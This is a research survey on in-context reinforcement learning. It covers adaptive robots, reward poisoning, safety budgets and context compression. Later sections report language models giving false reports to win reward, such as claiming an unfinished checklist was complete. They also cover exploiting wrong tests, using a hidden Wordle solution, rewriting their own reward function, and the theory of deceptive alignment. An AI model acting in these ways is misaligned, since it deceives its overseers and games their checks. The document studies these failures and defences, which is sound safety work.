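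Testers also have to make sure that removing the rewards removes the information in them. The ScienceWorld records in *Reward Is Enough* include a message that the task has failed, so a model can still learn that it failed when the zero reward is removed. Each control is also worth running in two ways. Altering the rewards in a finished record and asking for one more attempt isolates the effect of how the model reads the rewards. Altering them from the start also changes how the model explores and what record it collects, so the curves show the combined effect.

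## Using adaptive agents where conditions change

Fast adaptation is most clearly useful in robots, because a motor can burn out or a load can shift mid-task. In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, using simulations whose physics varied from run to run. The network's recurrent memory let it adjust to the friction and weight of the real hand as it worked.

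*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, applied the same idea to whole bodies. It used reinforcement learning to train one network on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. The network gets no description of the body it controls. As in RL², it keeps its memory after a fall, and training maximises reward over the whole lifetime. The memory covers at most the last 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 decisions per second.

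In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on ten existing robot designs that were not in its training set. They scored how far each robot moved towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for specialist controllers trained on each robot. A recurrent network trained the same way averaged 0.37. Practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankle joints, raising the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

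They then ran the same network on four real robots made by Unitree and changed the robots' bodies:

| Change to the real robot | What happened |
|---|---|
| One knee locked on a four-legged robot | It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds |
| Wheels locked while rolling | It switched to walking, and went back to rolling when the wheels were free again |
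| Lower legs cut off | It stepped in place, then after 7 to 8 seconds found that large swings of the thighs moved it forwards |
| Stilts attached | It took a few unsteady steps, then walked stably |
| Walking on two legs without ankle motors | It failed at the first attempt and walked stably on the third |

Liu and colleagues give no success rates for the real robots, so these demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible but not how often they happen. LocoFormer is an unusual case of in-context reinforcement learning because its policy, as they define it, reads past states and actions but not rewards. It doesn't need rewards because the robot's sensors register a tilt or a fall directly. It mainly learns from its context what kind of body it has, which is task inference over a very wide family of bodies. Training it took about 500 times as much computation as training a specialist.

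### When old evidence misleads

When the wheels locked, the robot's record of rolling normally became misleading. When they came free, its record of locked wheels became misleading in turn. Run and Ding call this kind of change non-stationarity, and measure the worth of an item $c$ in the context by how much it helps the agent now:

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)-Q(s_t,a_t\mid C_t\setminus\{c\})\right]$$

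The first term is the value of the action the agent chooses with $c$ in its context, and the second is the value of the action it chooses without $c$. A negative result means that the agent would do better if $c$ were deleted. An old record becomes useful again if the old conditions return, so age alone doesn't determine whether deleting it would help.

Suppose an agent knows that arm B of a bandit pays 40 per cent of the time, while arm A has paid 70 times in 100 pulls. Then A's payout rate drops to 20 per cent. An agent that averages all its pulls of A needs about 150 more before the average falls below 0.4, and it misses about 30 payouts in that time. If it averages only the last 20 pulls, it switches after about 12 and misses about 2.4. The short window is a disadvantage when nothing changes, because an average of 20 pulls is more than twice as noisy as an average of 100.

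Training on fixed tasks gives an agent no reason to learn such a window, because its evidence stays true for the whole lifetime and ignoring the older part would only lower its reward. In Dark Room, a cell that has given a reward once keeps doing so throughout training. If someone then moves the goal, the agent returns to the old cell and receives nothing. It never saw a rewarded cell stop giving reward in training, so it may search again or stand there until the episode ends. LocoFormer benefited from heavy disturbances during training, and probably also from its short memory, which loses evidence from before a change within 18 seconds.

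Varying the training tasks over time can prepare an agent for changing conditions, but the designers have to anticipate the kind of change. When the goal moves, old rewards become misleading but the agent's knowledge of its controls still holds, whereas reversing the controls invalidates that knowledge but not what the agent has learned about the goal's location. An agent that discarded its whole record after every surprise would have to relearn both. If the goal alternated between two cells, the agent would do best to remember both locations.

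Average return is a poor measure of how well an agent copes with change. In 100 episodes of Dark Room where the goal moves halfway through, one agent might earn 16 per episode before the move, nothing for the next 25 episodes, and then 16 again. Another might earn 12 throughout. Both average 12, but only the first goes a long time without reward. Run and Ding recommend reporting how long an agent takes to recover, how much outdated evidence harms it, and its dynamic regret, which compares its reward with that of the best policy under the rules in force at the time.

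### Corrupted rewards

A faulty sensor or deliberate tampering can also make rewards wrong when the task has not changed. An agent that learns in context continually uses rewards to adapt, so false ones can mislead it, and someone who tampers with them doesn't need access to its weights. A conventional policy with frozen weights is unaffected because it doesn't use rewards after training.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on the decision-pretrained transformer. In bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, a learned adversary could change the reward the agent saw on 40 per cent of pulls, with a penalty for large changes. They also trained a robust version of the transformer against a population of such adversaries, using the true best arm as the label. The table gives regret (lower is better), calculated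 from the true rewards.

| Agent | No corruption | Random corruption | Adversary trained against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB, version built to resist corruption | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| The same, with robust training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Robust training greatly reduced the damage from a targeted adversary but did not protect against random shifts in the arms' rewards. Its benefit also depended on the kind of adversary. The transformer trained on non-adaptive adversaries had a regret of 88.1 against an adversary that adapted to the agent's behaviour. Training against adaptive adversaries reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret to 21.3 when there was no corruption.

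Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 5-by-5 Dark Room with two goals of different value. The adversary cut the standard transformer's reward from 306.8 to 143.5. The robust version earned 242.2 under attack, but without an attack it earned 267.4, 13 per cent less than the standard transformer. Designers therefore have to decide how likely tampering is before they accept that loss.

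Guarding against false rewards may also slow adaptation to drift, because an agent that has learned to discount surprising rewards will presumably take longer to respond when a goal has really moved. Sasnauskas and colleagues kept each task fixed, so their experiments do not measure this delay.

### Staying within a safety limit

An agent that learns after deployment also makes its mistakes after deployment. A safety limit therefore has to hold while the agent is exploring, as well as once it has learned the task. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost to the usual reward and set a budget $\delta$ for each episode:

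$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right]\le\delta\ \text{ for every episode }k$$

Here $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its total cost. The method, SCARED, uses reinforcement learning over lifetimes and subtracts a penalty only for episodes that go over budget. The penalty grows during training as long as the worst episode exceeds the budget. The agent also receives the budget as an input, so a user can change it without retraining.

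One test was a 9-by-9 Dark Room with 25 hidden obstacles, where the agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it stepped on an obstacle. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Other tests used simulated vehicles with hidden hazards and simulated runners with a hidden speed limit. In all of these tests, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell over successive episodes, and a larger budget led to higher returns. Two methods that update their weights on each new task did worse.

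Algorithm distillation gave mixed results in these tests. On one running task, its costs rose while its returns fell. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tried to repair it with better training histories and a correction that operates after deployment. The correction makes actions with a high predicted cost $\hat c$ less likely, and adjusts its own strength $\lambda$ after every episode:

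$$\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda\hat c(a)},\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k)-\delta}{B_{\max}}$$

The step size is $\eta$, $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the environment's range, and the program keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed maximum. If two actions are equally likely at first and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, then $\lambda=2$ reduces the probability of the higher-cost action from 50 to 12 per cent. But $\lambda$ starts at zero on every new task, so the first episode gets no correction, which is a serious weakness if even the first accident could do great harm.

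Kwon and colleagues compared the corrected agent with an uncorrected agent trained separately on the same histories. The corrected agent had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. The correction itself does not explain all of these differences, because switching it off raised the corrected agent's average cost in four environments but lowered it in the fifth, a simulated four-legged body called Ant.

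Average cost was also an unreliable guide to safety. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, the corrected agent had a lower average cost than the plain one but went over budget more often, in 15.8 per cent of episodes against 12.3 per cent. The corrected agent went over budget even more often with the correction switched off, so the correction did not cause the difference. On Ant, the corrected agent went over budget about half as often as the plain one but by about twice as much each time. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

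Neither method guarantees that an agent will keep to its budget on a new task. SCARED constrains the expected cost, which single episodes can exceed, and the correction predicts only an action's immediate cost, not its later effects. Both also need a cost signal, so they cannot limit a hazard that nobody has thought to measure. All these tests took place in simulation.

### How long a context lasts

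Context length also limits how far back an agent can remember. The Adaptive Agent makes about 7.5 decisions per second, while a walking robot may make 50. The table shows how much time different memories cover at these two rates.

| Memory | Steps | At 7.5 decisions per second | At 50 decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 896 | 2 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Adaptive Agent, standard version | 1,800 | 4 minutes | 36 seconds |
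| Adaptive Agent, longest version | 7,200 | 16 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| ReLIC | 64,000 | 2 hours 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

A full day is 648,000 steps at the slower rate and 4.3 million at the faster one. Full attention over 648,000 steps compares about 210 billion pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as over ReLIC's 64,000 steps. A household robot that should remember what it learned the day before therefore needs some way to store less.

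Skipping steps is the simplest way to shorten the history. The version of the Adaptive Agent with the longest memory stored a summary of every fourth step, which would reduce a day to 162,000 entries. This often loses little information because neighbouring steps are so alike. For the same reason, the accuracy of value estimates in Xie and colleagues' analysis depends on an effective sample size smaller than the number of recorded steps. But skipping steps can lose a brief event, such as finding the key in Dark Key-to-Door, unless a stored summary includes it.

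A recurrent network, or a state-space model (a related design that is easier to train on long sequences), condenses the past into a memory of fixed size. Each step therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the agent has been running. But the network has to discard information before it is clear what will be needed later. Plain recurrent networks did badly in both the XLand and LocoFormer tests, where the transformers could look up particular moments from the past.

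With retrieval, the agent keeps its full history in an external store and loads only the most relevant parts into its context. Most systems look for records that resemble the current situation, but Run and Ding point out that similar records may not be valid. For example, after the goal moves in Dark Room, an agent in the centre would retrieve its best earlier episodes from there, which all lead to the wrong cell.

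### How far a history can be compressed

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much context a transformer needs to reproduce temporal-difference learning exactly. They consider the estimation of values for a fixed policy. Starting from zero, the estimate after $\ell$ updates over the whole record is

$$\hat v_\ell=\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}(\gamma\hat P)^j\,\hat r$$

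where $\hat r$ lists the average recorded reward in each state and $\hat P$ the recorded frequencies of moving from each state to each other one. Every update adds one more vector to the sum. The minimum number of context entries is the number of these vectors that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

In the earlier task that goes from A to B and then ends, the first vector contains the reward of 1 for leaving B, the second contains 0.9 of that reward, assigned to A, and all later vectors are zero. Two entries are therefore enough, however many episodes the record holds. If every state gave the same reward and the task never ended, one entry would be enough, because each vector would be a multiple of the one before.

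When the number of entries $m$ is below this minimum, the smallest achievable error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^m\max\{1,\,1/(m(1-\gamma))\}$. If the unknown constant is set to 1, reaching an error of 1 per cent takes about 44 entries when $\gamma$ is 0.9, 460 when it is 0.99 and 4,600 when it is 0.999. So the high discount factors that make early exploration worthwhile also make a history harder to compress.

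For 2,000 recorded steps over 24 states, Zhao and colleagues needed 2.5 kilobytes of memory, compared with 383 for the earlier construction by Wang and colleagues, which keeps every step. This comparison overstates the advantage of the new method, because a plain table of statistics is also much smaller than the full record. On another task, where a few vectors contained nearly all the information, a context accurate to 0.01 took 88.7 per cent less memory than such a table.

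The result covers a fixed policy in a world with a limited number of states, all of which the agent has visited. An agent that chooses its own actions also has to keep track of which ones it has hardly tried, and values under the current policy do not include that information. Compression also makes drift harder to handle, because once a summary has averaged the steps from before and after a change, there is no way to remove the stale ones.

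### Context or weight updates?

A robot with a newly locked knee is better off adapting in context than updating its weights. LocoFormer recovered within seconds, whereas a weight update needs enough experience to compute a useful gradient, and a robot that keeps falling may break before it collects enough. In-context learning also only requires the hardware to run the network. Moeini and colleagues add that the deployed hardware may be unable to compute gradients, that updates need careful tuning, and that fine-tuning can erase earlier skills.

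Weights can store more than context can, and they store it permanently. They can hold what a network learned from 100,000 robots, while LocoFormer's context holds the last 18 seconds. That is long enough to adapt to a broken leg, because every step provides fresh evidence of the damage, but it is a serious limitation for things the robot encounters rarely, such as a door that sticks in wet weather.

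Changes in context are much easier to undo than changes to the weights. Clearing the record restores the agent that its developers tested, and if the record is uncompressed, an operator can delete a single corrupted episode. Developers can also restore a saved copy of the weights, but they then lose everything the agent has learned since, because an update mixes the effects of many experiences. A sensible approach is to let the agent learn in context first and train it on the stored records later, once people have checked which lessons are still true and worth keeping.

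In 2022, soon after algorithm distillation appeared, one sceptic argued that the gains from in-context reinforcement learning would be a "rounding error" next to those from weight updates. The sceptic's main reason was that a context of only a few episodes loses early evidence too soon for anything but simple tasks. About two years later, the sceptic repeated this view.

The premise about length is now weaker, because ReLIC kept improving up to 64,000 steps. The prediction was also too strong about usefulness. A few seconds of context allowed the robot without lower legs to walk instead of stepping in place. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with the same weights and a harness that managed its context differently.

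But the sceptic was right that most of these agents' ability comes from training. LocoFormer's quick recoveries depend on its training with 100,000 simulated bodies, and five seconds of practice raised its average score in simulation by only 0.02. The cooking agents that Jing and colleagues tested hardly improved over 100 episodes with a new partner. None of these agents has yet built up skills in its context over days, as agents that learn through weight updates routinely do.

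## Adaptation towards the wrong goal

An agent that adapts quickly can quickly learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose a faulty sensor in Dark Room gives a reward of 1 per step on a cell two moves from the centre, as well as on the real goal five moves away. An agent that walks to the nearer cell and stays there receives 19 per episode, compared with 16 at the goal, so an agent that learns well from reward will end up on the wrong cell. Even a correct reward does not guarantee a good result, because training may produce an agent that pursues something other than what the reward measures.

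### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this second worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well. If the trained network also searches in this way, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the training objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results on the training tasks.

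Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so training cannot separate them. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of the door. They call this a failure of inner alignment, a mismatch between the learned objective and the training objective. The faulty cell in Dark Room is instead a failure of outer alignment, a mismatch between the training objective and what the designers wanted.

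Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* as the research that had come closest to producing mesa-optimisers. These agents learn with fixed weights, but this does not show that they search through plans, or that any such search pursues a goal other than their reward. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on internal structure; a bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. Research into that structure has found only hints of search. Fang and Rajan's maze solver marks a path backwards from the reward, which resembles planning, but the known constructions for temporal-difference learning update value estimates without comparing plans.

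In-context learning could correct a wrong goal. An ordinary policy that seeks red objects would go to one in every episode. An agent that reads its rewards can try the blue door after the red object gives no reward, if its training tasks varied enough that following reward worked better than following colour. The Adaptive Agent's preference for black cubes, or for objects on its left, largely disappeared after a demonstration.

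The most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective, then pursues that objective later. The model would need to have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, have some understanding that training is selecting it, and expect the selection to end. RL² does little to encourage such an objective, because neither memory nor reward carries over from one lifetime to the next. ReLIC comes slightly closer to these conditions, because it updates the weights in the middle of a lifetime and keeps the context. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model with memory across episodes could work out which behavior is rewarded in training before weight updates have corrected its objective, though they call this analysis speculative.

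### Should anyone have been surprised?

In 2020, Adam Scholl started a dispute about these agents on the forum LessWrong. His post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, and a 2018 paper from Botvinick's group. The group had used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on series of related tasks. To the researchers' surprise, the networks kept learning after training ended. Botvinick thought this would happen whenever a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. On bandit tasks that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the network, with its weights frozen, learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do.

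The result alarmed Scholl, who took it as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. He also pointed out, as a reason for comfort, that if the brain works the same way, as Botvinick's group proposed, then people seem to live with learned optimisers without regular catastrophe.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect a network that explores first and then settles on the best arm. Shah accepted calling this a learned learning algorithm, but objected that readers were changing their minds because of a result they could have predicted. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new, and added that it was not evidence about the network's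 internal structure, and so not really about mesa-optimisation.

Scholl answered that the researchers had been surprised too, although several had published on machine learning. He also found it hard to imagine how the RL² agent could navigate mazes without doing something that deserved to be called "search". Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, and no experiment can make the idea more or less likely. Another commenter suggested that a network could do well on such tasks with a crude rule, such as picking the recently best option 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Someone else replied that researchers in the field usually argue for something richer, an approximation to Bayesian inference.

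Shah had the better argument about what the result proves. But if adaptation after training follows from basic theory, it should also be common. Anyone who trains a network with memory on tasks with hidden facts should expect its behaviour to change during use, whether or not they intended it to learn.

### Language models and flawed rewards

The experiments on language models mostly concern outer alignment. Researchers give a model a reward that differs from what the designers want and observe whether feedback leads the model to exploit the difference. Such exploitation is called reward hacking or specification gaming.

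*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) uses five tasks from earlier work on reward tampering. In one, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist for an expensive training run is complete, but some items are not done. The model receives a reward of 1 if it reports that everything is complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, the program shows the model its score, asks it to reflect on how to improve, and lets it try again with the earlier attempts in its context.

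GPT-4o mini falsely reported a complete checklist in 2 per cent of 512 such runs, but never in 10,240 single attempts. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview made the same false report in up to 97 per cent of runs. In single attempts, the rate was 0.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 1.1 per cent for o1-mini. More attempts alone cannot explain the difference, since ten independent attempts at 1.1 per cent each would produce at least one false report only about 10 per cent of the time.

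Honesty could never earn the high reward in this experiment, so it shows that models can find a dishonest strategy through feedback, but not how often they would choose one when honest work could earn that reward too. The comparison changed the reward, the request to reflect and the record of past attempts all at once, so it cannot separate their effects. On the most extreme task, where the model could rewrite its own reward function, it never succeeded with in-context feedback alone.

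Other papers from 2024 define the problem differently. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, includes the harmful side effects that emerge when a model responds to feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, one model writes an essay, grades it under a second prompt and revises it, while human annotators grade it by the same criteria. If the model's grades diverge from the annotators', the revisions are exploiting the grader.

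Newer models are still vulnerable to incorrect feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) had models write a program and revise it over several turns, each time after seeing a test that the program had failed. In each of 184 problems, it swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower on hidden, correct tests after revising than at the start. Claude's programs kept getting worse, although they had kept improving on the original benchmark with correct tests. GPT-5 often made a wrong change and then reversed it when it next saw correct feedback.

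For most models, the most common fault was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Writing the expected answer directly into the program was relatively rare. "Hacking" may be too strong a word for reinterpreting the problem, since a human programmer who trusted the tests might do the same. But the effect on the user is similar, because the program does its job worse even though it fits the feedback better.

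*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle. The models kept their memory between games, and the solution was hidden where they could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they discovered and used this shortcut. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 showed no hacking in this set-up.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) used small gridworlds with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers want. In Side Effects, the shortest route pushes a box irreversibly into a corner. In Boat Race, the agent should go round a track clockwise. The agent, a language model, played three rounds of three episodes and rewrote its notes after each round. The table gives the visible reward and then the hidden score, as medians over three random seeds.

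| Task and model | Fixed prompt, no notes | Notes based on reward | Notes based on reward and danger warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 / 38 | 45 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
| Side Effects, Gemini 3 Flash | 45 / 35 | 45 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
| Boat Race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 / 20 | −5 / −10 | 10 / 20 |
| Boat Race, Gemini 3 Flash | 10 / 20 | 4 / 12 | 10 / 20 |

In Side Effects, reflecting on reward made Claude slightly less safe, while Gemini took the harmful route with or without notes. Gallego also describes the Boat Race result as reward hacking, but the models' own reflections led them to a policy that lowered both the visible reward and the hidden score. Results for individual seeds ranged from entirely right to almost entirely wrong, so three seeds give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

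### What a test from an empty context misses

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour as its context changes. A test that clears the context before every attempt therefore shows only how the agent behaves at the start of its lifetime. In Dark Room with the faulty sensor, an agent might spend its first attempt searching a harmless corner, and the test would miss anything it learned to do later.

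GPT-4o mini made no false reports in single attempts at the checklist task, which shows how misleading single-attempt tests can be. If 2 per cent of full runs contain a false report, testers need only 149 full runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If they see none, that result still applies only to runs of similar length with similar feedback.

Ordinary use can cause the change without a badly designed reward or an attacker. Al-Tawaha and Gu (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave agents a long series of unrelated office tasks involving records, forms and emails. Agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it, and the violations that memory caused tended to increase as the series got longer. A test at only one point in the series would miss this trend. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that particular incidents in an agent's experience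 could also trigger unsafe behaviour abruptly, which a slow trend in early tests would not have predicted. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests the same agent before and after a number of updates to its memory or other parts.

Tests from an empty context are still worth running, because some failures appear immediately. Gemini had no notes when it pushed the box into the corner, and models in *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) initially exploited flawed instructions at rates of 50 to 70 per cent.

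The way an agent adapts determines how far its behaviour can drift from what testers saw. If it recalls behaviour from training, the danger is limited to familiar behaviour in the wrong place. If it infers which task it faces, testers can vary the tasks within the family it knows and look for tasks it mistakes for others. An agent that runs a general learning algorithm is not limited to familiar behaviour or a known family of tasks. It can discover any strategy that earns reward, including ones the designers never considered, so testers have to look for loopholes in the reward as well as faults in the agent.

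Even if language models can only recall behavior from their training text, this limits them little, because that text contains many accounts of people cheating. The models that lied about the checklist may have recalled the idea instead of discovering it. Exploiting a reward doesn't require a general algorithm either, since an agent that only returns to rewarded cells will return to the cell with the faulty reward.

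### Safeguards and what they cost

Testing over long histories is the most direct remedy, but the agent has to produce the histories itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents' own experience with histories written by researchers, on tasks where the experience had gone out of date. Agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88 per cent of the time with a written history that ended by checking the stored result, largely because they copied the check. The written histories with a check revealed only about a fifth of the loss that the agents' own experience caused. Realistic tests therefore take many episodes. For a single task, 149 lifetimes of 100 episodes each come to 14,900 episodes.

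Resetting the memory keeps histories short enough to test, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned. It may also find the same exploit again, because neither its weights nor the reward has changed. If it usually finds the exploit within five episodes, a reset after every ten won't help much. A short context can't replace resets, because an agent that copies its latest episode can keep repeating an exploit long after the episode where it first found it has dropped out of the context.

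Operators can also freeze the memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that use a fixed store of past experience from agents that keep adding to it. With a fixed store, the agent keeps using the memory that testers examined before release, but it no longer learns from one task to the next.

Reviewing stored notes lets the agent keep learning, but someone has to decide which lessons are sound. After playing Side Effects for reward alone, one of Gallego's models wrote "Never move away from the goal's direction". A reviewer who knew about the box could have rejected this lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that storing only lessons that improved the episode they came from did not keep performance stable in the long run. It recommends trying each lesson temporarily and storing it only after an independent check. This requires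 more test runs and a check that people can trust.

Limiting who can supply rewards guards against faulty or hostile feedback but gives the agent less to learn from. Developers can also train a model to resist bad feedback. In *COBALT*, ordinary training raised the number of hacking errors by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced the number to 85. The model trained on these examples did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, apparently because it had also become less likely to act on good feedback. Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar trade-off with corrupted rewards.

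With a separate danger signal, like the one in the last column of Gallego's table, designers don't have to express everything they want in a single number. Gallego derived the warnings directly from the hidden score, but in practice a person or a monitoring program would have to recognise dangerous actions. When half of all safe steps also triggered a warning, the hidden scores fell by 15 per cent on average and by 59 per cent in the worst environment.

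*Specification Self-Correction* has the model criticise its own answer and then rewrite the flawed instructions it had exploited. This typically removed more than 90 per cent of the flaw. But it also lets the model edit the standard people judge it by, so a person should approve the new version.

### Reading, erasing and replaying a context

A context is easier to undo than a weight update, which also helps operators find out why an agent's behaviour has changed. They can save the context, remove one entry, run the agent again and see whether the behaviour persists. The simplest version of this test compares an agent with and without its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, every model tested had an unsafe rate of zero without memory.

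*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses replay more precisely. It saves the state of a simulated environment and records the action that the agent chose from memory. It then repeats that action from the saved state, changing one assumed fact at a time, to find out which facts must be true for the action to be safe. The agent could then check those facts before acting. But exact replay needs a simulator, because nobody can restore a customer's inbox or a busy warehouse to precisely its earlier state.

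Operators can also repeat the release tests during deployment. They could copy a working agent's context every week, run the copy on a set of safety tasks and then delete it. This would test the agent with the experience it has gathered so far. Some agents' contexts are harder to read than others. Anyone can read a language model's written notes, although the notes may omit what drives its behaviour. The Adaptive Agent's memory consists of long lists of numbers, which an operator can erase or copy but not read directly.

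Clearing an agent's context does not undo what the agent has already done, and it may not remove a learned behaviour once developers have trained the model on the record. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-reward attempts that it had found through feedback in context. In two of three training runs, the resulting model occasionally rewrote its own reward function on its first attempt, starting from an empty context. Models trained on single attempts never did, although two of those three runs ended early for lack of training examples. The experiments were small and the behaviour was very rare, but clearing the context could no longer remove it because it was in the weights.
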